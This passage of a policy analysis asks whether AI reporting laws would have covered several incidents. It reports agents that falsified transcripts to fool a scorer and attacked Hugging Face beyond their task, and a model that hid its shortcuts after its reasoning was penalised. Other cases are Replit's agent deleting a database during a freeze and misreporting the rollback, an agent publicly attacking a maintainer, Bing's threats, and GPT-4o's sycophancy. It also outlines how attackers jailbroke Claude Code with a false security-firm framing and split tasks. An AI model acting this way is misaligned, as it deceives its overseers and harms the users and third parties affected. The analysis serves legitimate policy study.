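The weights clause does not cover the disclosed break-in, which involved another company's servers, not the weights of a frontier model. The loss-of-control clause is much closer, because OpenAI's agents spent days doing things the company had not asked for, until their victim stopped them. But that clause requires death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody.

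The incident does not meet the catastrophe clause because the harm, an intrusion and its clean-up, was far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. At a hearing in August, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. The incident does easily meet the clause's conduct test, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no human directing them.

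The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report, because its loss-of-control clause also covered damage to "rights in money or property", which could include the cost of dealing with a break-in.

### The deception clause

That leaves the deception clause, the only one of the four that doesn't require actual harm. Lawyers could dispute each of its three conditions.

The clause requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The falsified transcripts look like an example, because a transcript is the main record of what an agent has done. OpenAI could argue that its agents were cheating on a test, not trying to deceive the company. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsification was always about tricking the automated scorer, never people, and OpenAI had not switched on the check they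 were trying to defeat. Still, the scorer was part of OpenAI's testing system, and a false record misleads whoever reads it. The clause has no exception for automated controls, so this condition is probably met.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to measure how well models attack practice targets. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower. The impossible tasks may have pushed agents towards cheating, but nobody made them impossible on purpose. OpenAI's best argument would be that any hacking test invites a model to get around controls, but the model was only supposed to get around the practice targets' controls. The exception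 also doesn't cover the other three clauses. If a model injured someone during a test, the developer would have to report it under the loss-of-control clause even if the test had been designed to provoke exactly that behaviour.

The hardest condition to meet is the last, that the model used the deceptive techniques "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". On a strict reading, the deception itself must demonstrate the risk. The deception that investigators found consisted of small trials, and the alarming part of the incident was the attack. OpenAI could also point out that it had turned off its usual safeguards for the test and that the main model was never going to be released to the public.

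On the other hand, the falsified records came from a group of agents that was attacking a real company at the time. If monitoring can fail then, it can fail when the stakes are higher, and SB 53 covers risks from internal use as well as from products on sale. Evidence on whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances would help settle the point, but the investigators' remit did not include this.

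The verdict under SB 53 is therefore "arguable" and depends on how "materially increased catastrophic risk" is interpreted. It is also unclear how much OpenAI knew about the falsified transcripts by the reporting deadline. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest, so a report would have been due by 5 August, when the outside investigators had made only the first of their three visits. A back-test should not assume that OpenAI knew by then what the investigators worked out later in the month.

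### What California officials said

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told two Assembly committees that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. According to the CalMatters transcript, he also said that everything the state knew about the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure.

Snow did not say which clause had decided the matter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described the threshold to him as injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars of damage. She had said earlier that the loss-of-control clause also required harm on that scale. That is the catastrophe clause's threshold, and a single bodily injury is enough for the loss-of-control clause. Neither of them mentioned the deception clause in their exchange. The California State Assembly's staff paper for the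 hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it and lists only death, bodily injury and damage above a billion dollars.

The official reading is defensible, but the officials did not publicly address the only clause in real doubt. Snow was also speaking 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but doesn't explain why the law did not cover this incident.

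When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal, Snow gave no number. She thought the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than it would have from reports under the law. She may be right about this case, since SB 53 reports are confidential and OpenAI published a long account. But voluntary disclosure was also incomplete, since OpenAI had not made public a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked the company to that incident in early September.

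SB 53 gives the state one other source of information about internal testing. Large developers must send it summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which Snow said arrive quarterly. A summary might mention an escape, but only if the developer thought it relevant to the assessment, and perhaps months later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

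### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. He told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were "multiple" ways to trigger the bill.

He is right that several of the bill's categories fit. One covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face when asked to attack practice targets. Another covered a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which describes a test environment that failed to contain the model. The definition had no exception for evaluations.

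However, every category also required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. Wiener could argue that the risk rose while hundreds of unsupervised agents had access to servers that much of the AI industry uses. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for information about a scoring program, and that the danger was no greater after the attack than before it. It might even have been smaller, since both companies then repaired their defences.

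Wiener's claim is plausible but less certain than he suggests, so the verdict under SB 1047 is "arguable". His case is stronger than it would be under SB 53, because the whole incident counts as evidence, not only the deception. The RAISE Act as New York first passed it would have covered the incident. It required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and an attack like this, which nobody had told the models to carry out, is evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought.

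### The European rules and the rest of the panel

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, and it was probably required to. It has signed the Code of Practice, which requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, and the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July, so its first report was due by 26 July. The case is simpler because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, so OpenAI could not argue that it had kept all the models in-house.

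The case for mandatory reporting would be harder to make for a company that had not signed the Code, because the attack would have to fit one of the AI Act's four harms, most likely serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians consider the incident reportable under the Act, but a company could dispute whether a break-in that destroyed little is serious harm.

Article 73 doesn't apply, because a model being tested for hacking skills is not a high-risk system under the Act. New York's amended law and the Illinois law have nearly the same clauses as California's, so the verdict under them is also "arguable", with a shorter deadline. The attack was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions, because it infringed another company's rights and harmed its property. The federal request for disclosure came three months later and would have covered the attack, but it created no duty to report.

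### Anthropic's three intrusions

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to a CalMatters transcript of the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told the model that it had none. The three organisations had names very similar to those of the practice targets. Guru said that the intrusions had affected no customer data, and she stressed that Claude had not broken out of anything.

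That last point affects how the loss-of-control clause applies. OpenAI's agents left the area where the company had put them, whereas Anthropic and its contractor had put Claude in the wrong place and told it to attack. It is hard to call that a loss of control if the model took the real companies for practice targets. Guru's testimony leaves some doubt about whether it did. She said at one point that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, and at another that Claude realised it had internet access. If a model carried on after realising that the targets were real, the case for loss of control would be much stronger.

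The answer makes no difference under SB 53. Nobody was injured and Guru described no deception, so the verdict is "below severity". She also told the committees that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the verdict for that model would be "outside scope" regardless of severity.

The verdict is "arguable" under all three of the broader texts. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, Anthropic would have to explain why a test environment with an open internet connection was not a critical failure of controls. It could say that the models used very basic techniques, which show little about the risk of a catastrophe. Under the EU's Code, which Anthropic has also signed, the three break-ins are clearly breaches, but whether they were serious breaches is disputable.

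Anthropic found these intrusions only because it searched for them, which it did because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a failure. SB 53's reporting clause doesn't require developers to search their logs. Article 55 goes somewhat further by requiring providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. Anthropic's search also shows that news of one company's failure can lead others to find their own, a benefit of reporting that no single verdict captures.

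### Twenty visa applications

In a much smaller case, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Like the intrusions, this affected a real organisation, but the harm was at most some wasted time for officials.

No rule in the panel would have required a report. The incident did not cause the injury that SB 53 requires or any of the four harms in the EU's definition. It also did not pose the risk of critical harm that the broader American texts require, because 20 unfinished forms had no plausible connection to mass casualties. The AI Act's high-risk category for visa software covers systems that authorities use to assess applications, not systems that fill them in. Under the OECD's terms, this was at most a hazard, because a model that could file 20 applications could perhaps file 200,000 and block the service for people who need it.

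### Google's training accident

Google's case affected no one outside the company. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text to check what a model is doing.

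The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving, when it had largely stopped leaving evidence. Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The deception clause is again the only part of SB 53 that could apply. Its exception for evaluations does not rule this case out, because the concealment arose during training that nobody had designed to produce it. But it is unclear whether leaving something out counts as a "deceptive technique", particularly when the developer's own penalty had taught the model to do it. The verdict is "below severity" because the clause also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Shortcuts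 in training tasks are far less serious than 50 deaths, and Google found the problem itself. Some safety researchers would object that written reasoning is among the best means of noticing a dangerous model, so anything that silently makes it unreliable raises every other risk. That is a good reason to publish the finding, as Google did, but a weak basis for saying that this run met the risk condition.

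The result is the same under the broader texts. The misapplied penalty was a failure of a technical control, but probably not a critical one, and its link to a critical harm is just as remote. No EU rule applies either, because the accident caused none of the harms those rules list.

### When does a bad test result become an incident?

The argument for excluding tests from reporting rules is that tests exist to find failures. A developer whose test reveals that its model will deceive people has done what regulators want. If it had to file a report, it would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. The number of reports could also be unmanageable, given that Anthropic had 141,000 logs from its cybersecurity tests alone. And some tests are deliberately unlike normal use, because a developer has to turn off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do.

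Lindsay made a version of this argument at the August hearing. He said the lesson of the Hugging Face incident was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". The investigators felt a similar pressure. METR acknowledged that its researchers knew, while drafting and editing their report, that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

This argument works well for what a test reveals about a model, but not for a test's effects on other people. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, so from its perspective the event was an attack. If a car leaves a test track and hits a passer-by, the police treat it as a road accident. A duty to report such effects would also discourage testing less, because developers could avoid having to report by containing their tests properly.

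SB 53 does not draw the line there. In the deception clause, the line depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, and in the other three it depends on injury or catastrophe. No clause treats the boundary of the test environment as important in itself. An attack that crosses that boundary and injures nobody is therefore reportable only if it also involves deception of the right kind. US law in general leaves a similar gap for alarming behaviour in tests, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

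A rule that required reporting whenever a model's actions reached outside a test would capture minor incidents, such as the 20 visa applications. It would also capture an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted something on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI disclosed that incident the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Neither the applications nor the post did much damage, so the rule would need a minimum level of harm, though this could be far lower than bodily injury.

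Other cases include both a test result and something closer to an incident. In April, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system and sent a message back, as a researcher had challenged it to do. It then found a way to the wider internet, which was not part of the challenge. The breakout was a test result because the researcher had requested it, but finding a way to the wider internet is closer to an incident.

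Google's accident would still count as testing under any such line, although other developers could learn more from it than from the visa forms. Reporting findings like this is more useful for learning than for accountability, so publication or confidential sharing between companies may work better than a legal duty with a 15-day deadline and a fine.

### Verdicts

| Rule | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's three intrusions | Visa applications | Google's training accident |
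|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials say it was not reportable | Below severity: no injury. Outside scope for the model that was not a frontier model | Below severity: no injury | Below severity: "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Caught: serious cybersecurity breach. Arguable without the Code | Arguable: whether the breaches were "serious" | Below severity: none of the listed harms | Below severity: none of the listed harms |
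| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Arguable: "demonstrably increases the risk" | Arguable: "demonstrably increases the risk" | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Below severity: link to a critical harm too remote |
| RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Caught: "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Arguable: "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Below severity: link to a critical harm too remote |
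| OECD definitions (no duty) | Incident | Incident | Hazard at most | Hazard at most |

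## Would accidents and misuse involving deployed agents have been reported?

A developer can watch what happens when it tests its own model, but once the model is on sale, a customer or a thief may be running it, and the developer may learn of a failure late or never. But SB 53 puts the whole duty to report on the developer. The four failures below involved agents run by someone other than the developer, and the losses range from a contact list to $6.3 billion.

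### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Tom's Hardware quotes a later message in which the agent wrote that it had "violated explicit instructions". The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

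The loss was temporary. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he then posted that "the rollback did work" (reproduced by LatestLY). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, learned of the deletion from Lemkin's public posts. He offered a refund (SFist, 2025), and the fixes included keeping test databases separate from live ones (Fortune, 2025).

Replit, which sold the agent, and the developer of the model inside it could both conceivably owe a report. Replit is not known to have trained a frontier model, so it is outside SB 53's scope. The verdicts in this section therefore apply to the model's developer, and they assume the model was large enough to be covered unless the facts suggest otherwise.

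For that developer, the incident would be "below severity". An agent that deletes a database after being told to change nothing could reasonably count as loss of control, but it injured nobody. The deception clause doesn't apply either. The agent made a false statement about the rollback and, according to Leo's Lightbulbs, invented about 4,000 user accounts, but the clause requires a model to mislead its developer, not just the developer's customers.

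This would have been a closer case under the draft of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025, ten days before Lemkin's posts, because lawyers could have argued over whether a temporary deletion counts as damage to property rights.

Both broad American texts require a link to critical harm, which the loss of a contact list does not have, although the deletion fits SB 1047's phrase "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" almost perfectly. In Europe, a coding agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply. The rule for general-purpose models requires serious harm to property, which is hard to claim when the owner recovered the data. If the rollback had failed, the European verdict might have changed to "arguable", but the Californian one would have stayed the same.

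### Espionage through Claude Code

The next case is unusual because the developer noticed it first. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, warned the affected organisations and published a report in November.

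Nobody has estimated the damage in dollars. Organisations that change their passwords still cannot make documents secret again after a foreign government has copied them.

Under SB 53, the case again falls short on harm. Claude was doing what its users asked, so there was no obvious loss of control, and nobody was injured. That leaves the catastrophe clause, whose conditions include that no human meaningfully supervised the attack. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, which sounds like meaningful supervision, but nobody can follow an agent that sends several requests a second. Either way, the case is "below severity" because there is no evidence of a loss near one billion dollars.

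The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, would have required a report, because break-ins at government agencies and large companies are serious cybersecurity breaches on any ordinary reading. The first report would have been due within five days of Anthropic becoming aware that its model was involved. That deadline would have fallen in September or very early October, at least a month before the public heard about the break-ins. Without the Code, the verdict would be "arguable", as it was for the attack on Hugging Face.

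The broad American texts give the same results here as for Hugging Face. The RAISE Act of June 2025 would probably have required the campaign to be reported as unauthorised use of a model, because an agent that can do most of the work of state hackers is evidence that the risk of a much larger attack has grown. SB 1047 has stricter wording, so whether it would have required a report is "arguable".

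Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten cases, including an AI-assisted state espionage attack, which triggered immediate escalation. The framework has a short list of events, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or loss of developer control, that trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They would reserve these triggers for situations where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Anthropic was in roughly that last position, since it could see its model attacking but had only a partial view of what the attackers did with the documents.

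### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The theft involved an AI tool, and the loss was more than six times SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so it looks like the sort of event the law was written to cover.

Binance published its own account on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence:

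1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered programming tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September, a second engineer went through interviews for a job that did not exist. The "assignment" he downloaded contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used this second engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the man from June.
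4. On 29 October, they logged on to one wallet engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the other, and ran a script that emptied the wallets.

The transfers began at 20:05 UTC. The last came at 23:56, while Binance was trying to stop the theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

About 2.85 billion dollars had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, which leaves 3.45 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that another 2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Even if Binance recovered both sums in full, it would be short by 1.1 billion dollars, which is still above the threshold. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says the exchange had replaced 98% of customers' affected holdings by 31 October. But much of that came from Binance's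 reserves, which moves the loss from the customers to the company without reducing it.

So the size test is the easy part. The rest of the catastrophe clause looks like this:

| Condition in SB 53 | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer owes the report | Binance is an exchange. Whoever developed the model behind its tool might qualify | Unknown |
| The model took more than 10^26 operations to train | Binance does not appear to have named the model | Unknown |
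| The model engaged in one of the listed kinds of conduct | People planned and carried out the theft | No |
| More than one billion dollars, in a single incident | 6.3 billion dollars in under four hours | Yes |
| The model materially contributed | The hackers used the tool to reach two wallet engineers' computers | Disputed |
| The developer discovered the incident | Binance disclosed the tool's role on 3 November | Only if the developer knew that Binance was using its model |

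The conduct condition rules out the Binance theft, because nothing on SB 53's list fits it. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes a former FBI deputy director who says North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction, but funding a weapon is different from a model explaining how to build one. Binance did lose control of its tool, but hackers took it through an employee's computer, and nothing suggests that the model itself escaped anyone's control.

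The theft was also under human oversight for five months. People invented an employer, conducted interviews and logged on to the last computer themselves. Even the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably automated under human supervision and not done by an AI agent, according to Tom Robinson of the tracing firm Elliptic, whom Greig also quotes.

The verdict is therefore "outside scope", and would be the same if the model turned out to be a frontier model whose help was essential. But Binance's account, as reported, does not explain what the tool did on 20 October, and this gap could weaken the verdict. If the tool was an agent that got into two computers on its own after a one-line instruction, a lawyer could call that step an unsupervised cyberattack. The developer would answer that the money was taken nine days later, when people ran the script.

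The causal question is harder than the conduct question, and it would matter under a differently worded rule. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was a classic technique and that "none of it required a model". He is probably right, but the hackers used the tool to reach two computers, then took the crucial credentials from one and launched the theft from the other. That looks like a material contribution, unless they had another way in that was just as good.

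The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered models that only assist in a cyberattack, so the Binance case would have passed the conduct test and become "arguable". The main dispute would have been whether the model's contribution was material. If it was, and the developer recognised its model in Binance's account on 3 November, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 18 November.

The verdict under SB 1047 is also "arguable". The loss is far above the law's minimum for critical harm, and hackers who use an exchange's tool without permission are plainly unauthorised users, so the dispute would be over whether their use "materially enabled" the harm. Under the first RAISE text, it would be over whether a hijacked office tool is evidence of a growing risk from models that act alone. The verdict is "arguable" again under Europe's Article 55, which covers harm to which a model "indirectly" leads.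 A loss of 6.3 billion dollars is serious harm to property, but the company that supplied the model would have to know, or reasonably suspect, that its model was involved.

The theft is an AI incident under the OECD's definition because the use of an AI system indirectly led to a loss of property. The OECD's monitoring site had already classed much smaller thefts as AI incidents, though its summaries are machine-written and do not represent the organisation's official views. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers AI-assisted hacks that took just over 600 million dollars in total, about a tenth of what Binance lost.

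### An agent with no known owner

Somebody knows which model was involved in the Binance case, but there may be nobody who knows which model ran the agent in incident 1373 of the AI Incident Database. In February 2026, this agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

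The post harmed Shambaugh's reputation but caused no financial loss to measure. The harm is only partly reversible, because other people can copy a post before its author deletes it. Shambaugh knew about the post at once because he was its target. The person running the agent later contacted him anonymously and denied having told it to write the post. No single developer would have seen everything the agent did because, as this person explained, it had switched between models from several companies.

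Even if one of those developers had managed to trace the agent to its own model, SB 53 would not have required a report. It is debatable whether an agent is out of control when its owner has left it alone, but nobody suffered a bodily injury, so the rating is "below severity". The broad American texts give the same result, because a hostile blog post falls far short of mass casualties. The European rule is less clear. A dossier on a named person might breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the Commission's draft guidance would count only large-scale infringements. The rating under that rule is therefore "arguable", though no company can be identified as the one that should have reported.

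The case is nearly trivial as a single event, but it is worth recording because an agent put pressure on a person who had refused it something, and the same behaviour could do real damage with a different target. Gomez and colleagues' framework has a middle category for events like this, called an "alert", which leads to information-sharing but not to a full international response. A case they label "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent" fell into that category. The laws in the panel have no middle category, so an event is either reportable or not.

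Untraceable agents will probably become more common. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded tools were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Many people also run open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and that this worm could change its strategy as it spread. If someone released a worm like that, the model's developer would have no logs to search, and whoever did have the logs would have a strong reason not to report the incident.

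### Who sees the harm, and who must report it

Lemkin, Binance and Shambaugh all saw the harm before any model developer could have. SB 53 didn't require any of them to tell the developer, and a developer can't report an event it never hears about. In the Claude Code case, by contrast, Anthropic was the developer and learned of the event first.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. None of the agents in these cases was a high-risk system, so the duty would not have applied.

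Matias and Zhang recommend that reporting cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also argue that rules should take into account an agent's autonomy, where it works and which tools it can use, because the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to any of these. Their approach seems right for the Binance case, because the exchange knew more than anyone else about what its tool had done. The difficulty is the volume of reports, since there are a handful of frontier developers but a huge number of companies that use agents. Most of what those companies could report would be closer to the Replit incident than to the Binance one.

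Even the company using the agent may find out late. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview was fake can report it only by telling his employer that he was using a company laptop to look for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. But any deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident depends on someone inside the company being willing to speak up.

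Recovery also affects whether an incident is reportable, because the laws in the panel mostly apply to the harm that remains. A good backup can therefore turn a reportable event into an unreportable one. Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four layers: containing the event, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and undoing the effects on society. Replit's incident was reversed at every layer within days. Binance contained the theft in four hours and has rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, but a large part of the money is gone. Basing reports on remaining harm is backwards for engineers, because the agent that ignored a freeze was equally dangerous whether or not Replit's rollback feature could restore Lemkin's data.

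### Verdicts

| Rule | Replit's deleted database | Claude Code espionage | Binance theft | Attack on a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Below severity: no injury | Below severity: no injury and no known billion-dollar loss | Outside scope: "no meaningful human oversight" | Below severity: no injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Below severity: data recovered | Caught: serious cybersecurity breach. Arguable without the Code | Arguable: which model, and what its provider knew | Arguable: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, with no known provider |
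| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Arguable: "demonstrably increases the risk" | Arguable: whether the use "materially enabled" the harm | Below severity: no link to a critical harm |
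| RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Caught: "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Arguable: "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Below severity: no link to a critical harm |
| OECD definitions (no duty) | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident |

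## Would chatbot breakdowns and the sycophancy rollback have been reported?

The chatbots in this section only produced text, unlike the agents in the previous section. Microsoft's chatbot threatened users, Air Canada's gave a customer false advice about a refund, xAI's praised Hitler, and OpenAI's flattered people and encouraged their worst impulses. Each failure embarrassed the company in public, and three of the four companies changed their products within days of the publicity. All four failures happened before any of the panel's binding rules applied.

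### Bing's threats

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a student, got it to reveal its confidential instructions. When he later asked what it knew about him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), it also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted the message.

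Microsoft said the chatbot tended to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day, as My Modern Met reported, and left the chatbot running.

No rule in the panel would have required a report of the chatbot's threats against von Hagen. Under SB 53, the duty to report would fall on OpenAI, and only if the model was large enough, which is doubtful for a model of that age. A lawyer could call the threats a loss of control, but they caused no bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice would not require a report for the same reason. Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel in danger because the chatbot could do so little.

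Bing's threats also lacked the link to a critical harm that the broader American texts require, because Bing could not carry them out. An agent with a browser, programming tools and somebody's passwords could write the same message today, and the RAISE Act of June 2025 might have required a report of it. Bing's threats were a hazard under the OECD's terms.

### Air Canada's refund advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, in effect,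 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

None of the rules that would create a reporting duty covers this case. Air Canada is not known to have developed a large model, and answering questions about fares is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The chatbot may not have used a language model at all. Moffatt consulted it nearly three weeks before ChatGPT launched, and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. If it was an AI system, this was an incident under the OECD's definition, because a customer lost money.

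A report to an AI regulator would have added little to what the tribunal did, except that it might have revealed how many other passengers received the same advice. An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the tribunal's decision mentions no other customers.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that posts publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, the company changed some of the code behind it. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, the change accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* adds that this made Grok susceptible to other users' posts,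 including extremist ones.

The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline and deleted many of the posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reported that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan, and that Poland complained to the European Commission about insults to its politicians.

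The hateful posts fall below SB 53's severity threshold because they are not known to have injured anyone. They also fall below the threshold in the broader American texts, because they are far less severe than mass casualties.

The European result is less certain. Antisemitic posts seen by a large audience affect the right not to suffer discrimination, so they could fall under the fundamental-rights clause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits that clause to large-scale infringements, to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. Its examples include biased hiring software and credit scoring, but none involve offensive speech.

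The draft covers high-risk systems and expressly leaves aside the reporting duty for general-purpose models, so the narrow reading may not apply to a company like xAI, even though the underlying definition is the same. The word "obligations" is also a complication, because somebody would have to name the rule of EU law that xAI broke, and EU law on racist speech mostly binds governments and online platforms, not companies that make chatbots.

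The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "hateful" and "radicalising" content among the risks that companies should consider when they assess a model, but its reporting section has no matching category. A report would still depend on the fundamental-rights clause, so the verdict is "arguable". The OECD's definition is easier to meet because it includes harm to communities, so the posts were an incident under it.

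### How OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which the model praised the hunger of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

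A change in training caused the sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

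An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but averaging the two signals puts the flattering answer ahead, 7 to 6.5. Each signal may be useful by itself, and OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when it tested them individually. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

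Before the release, the evidence looked mostly good:

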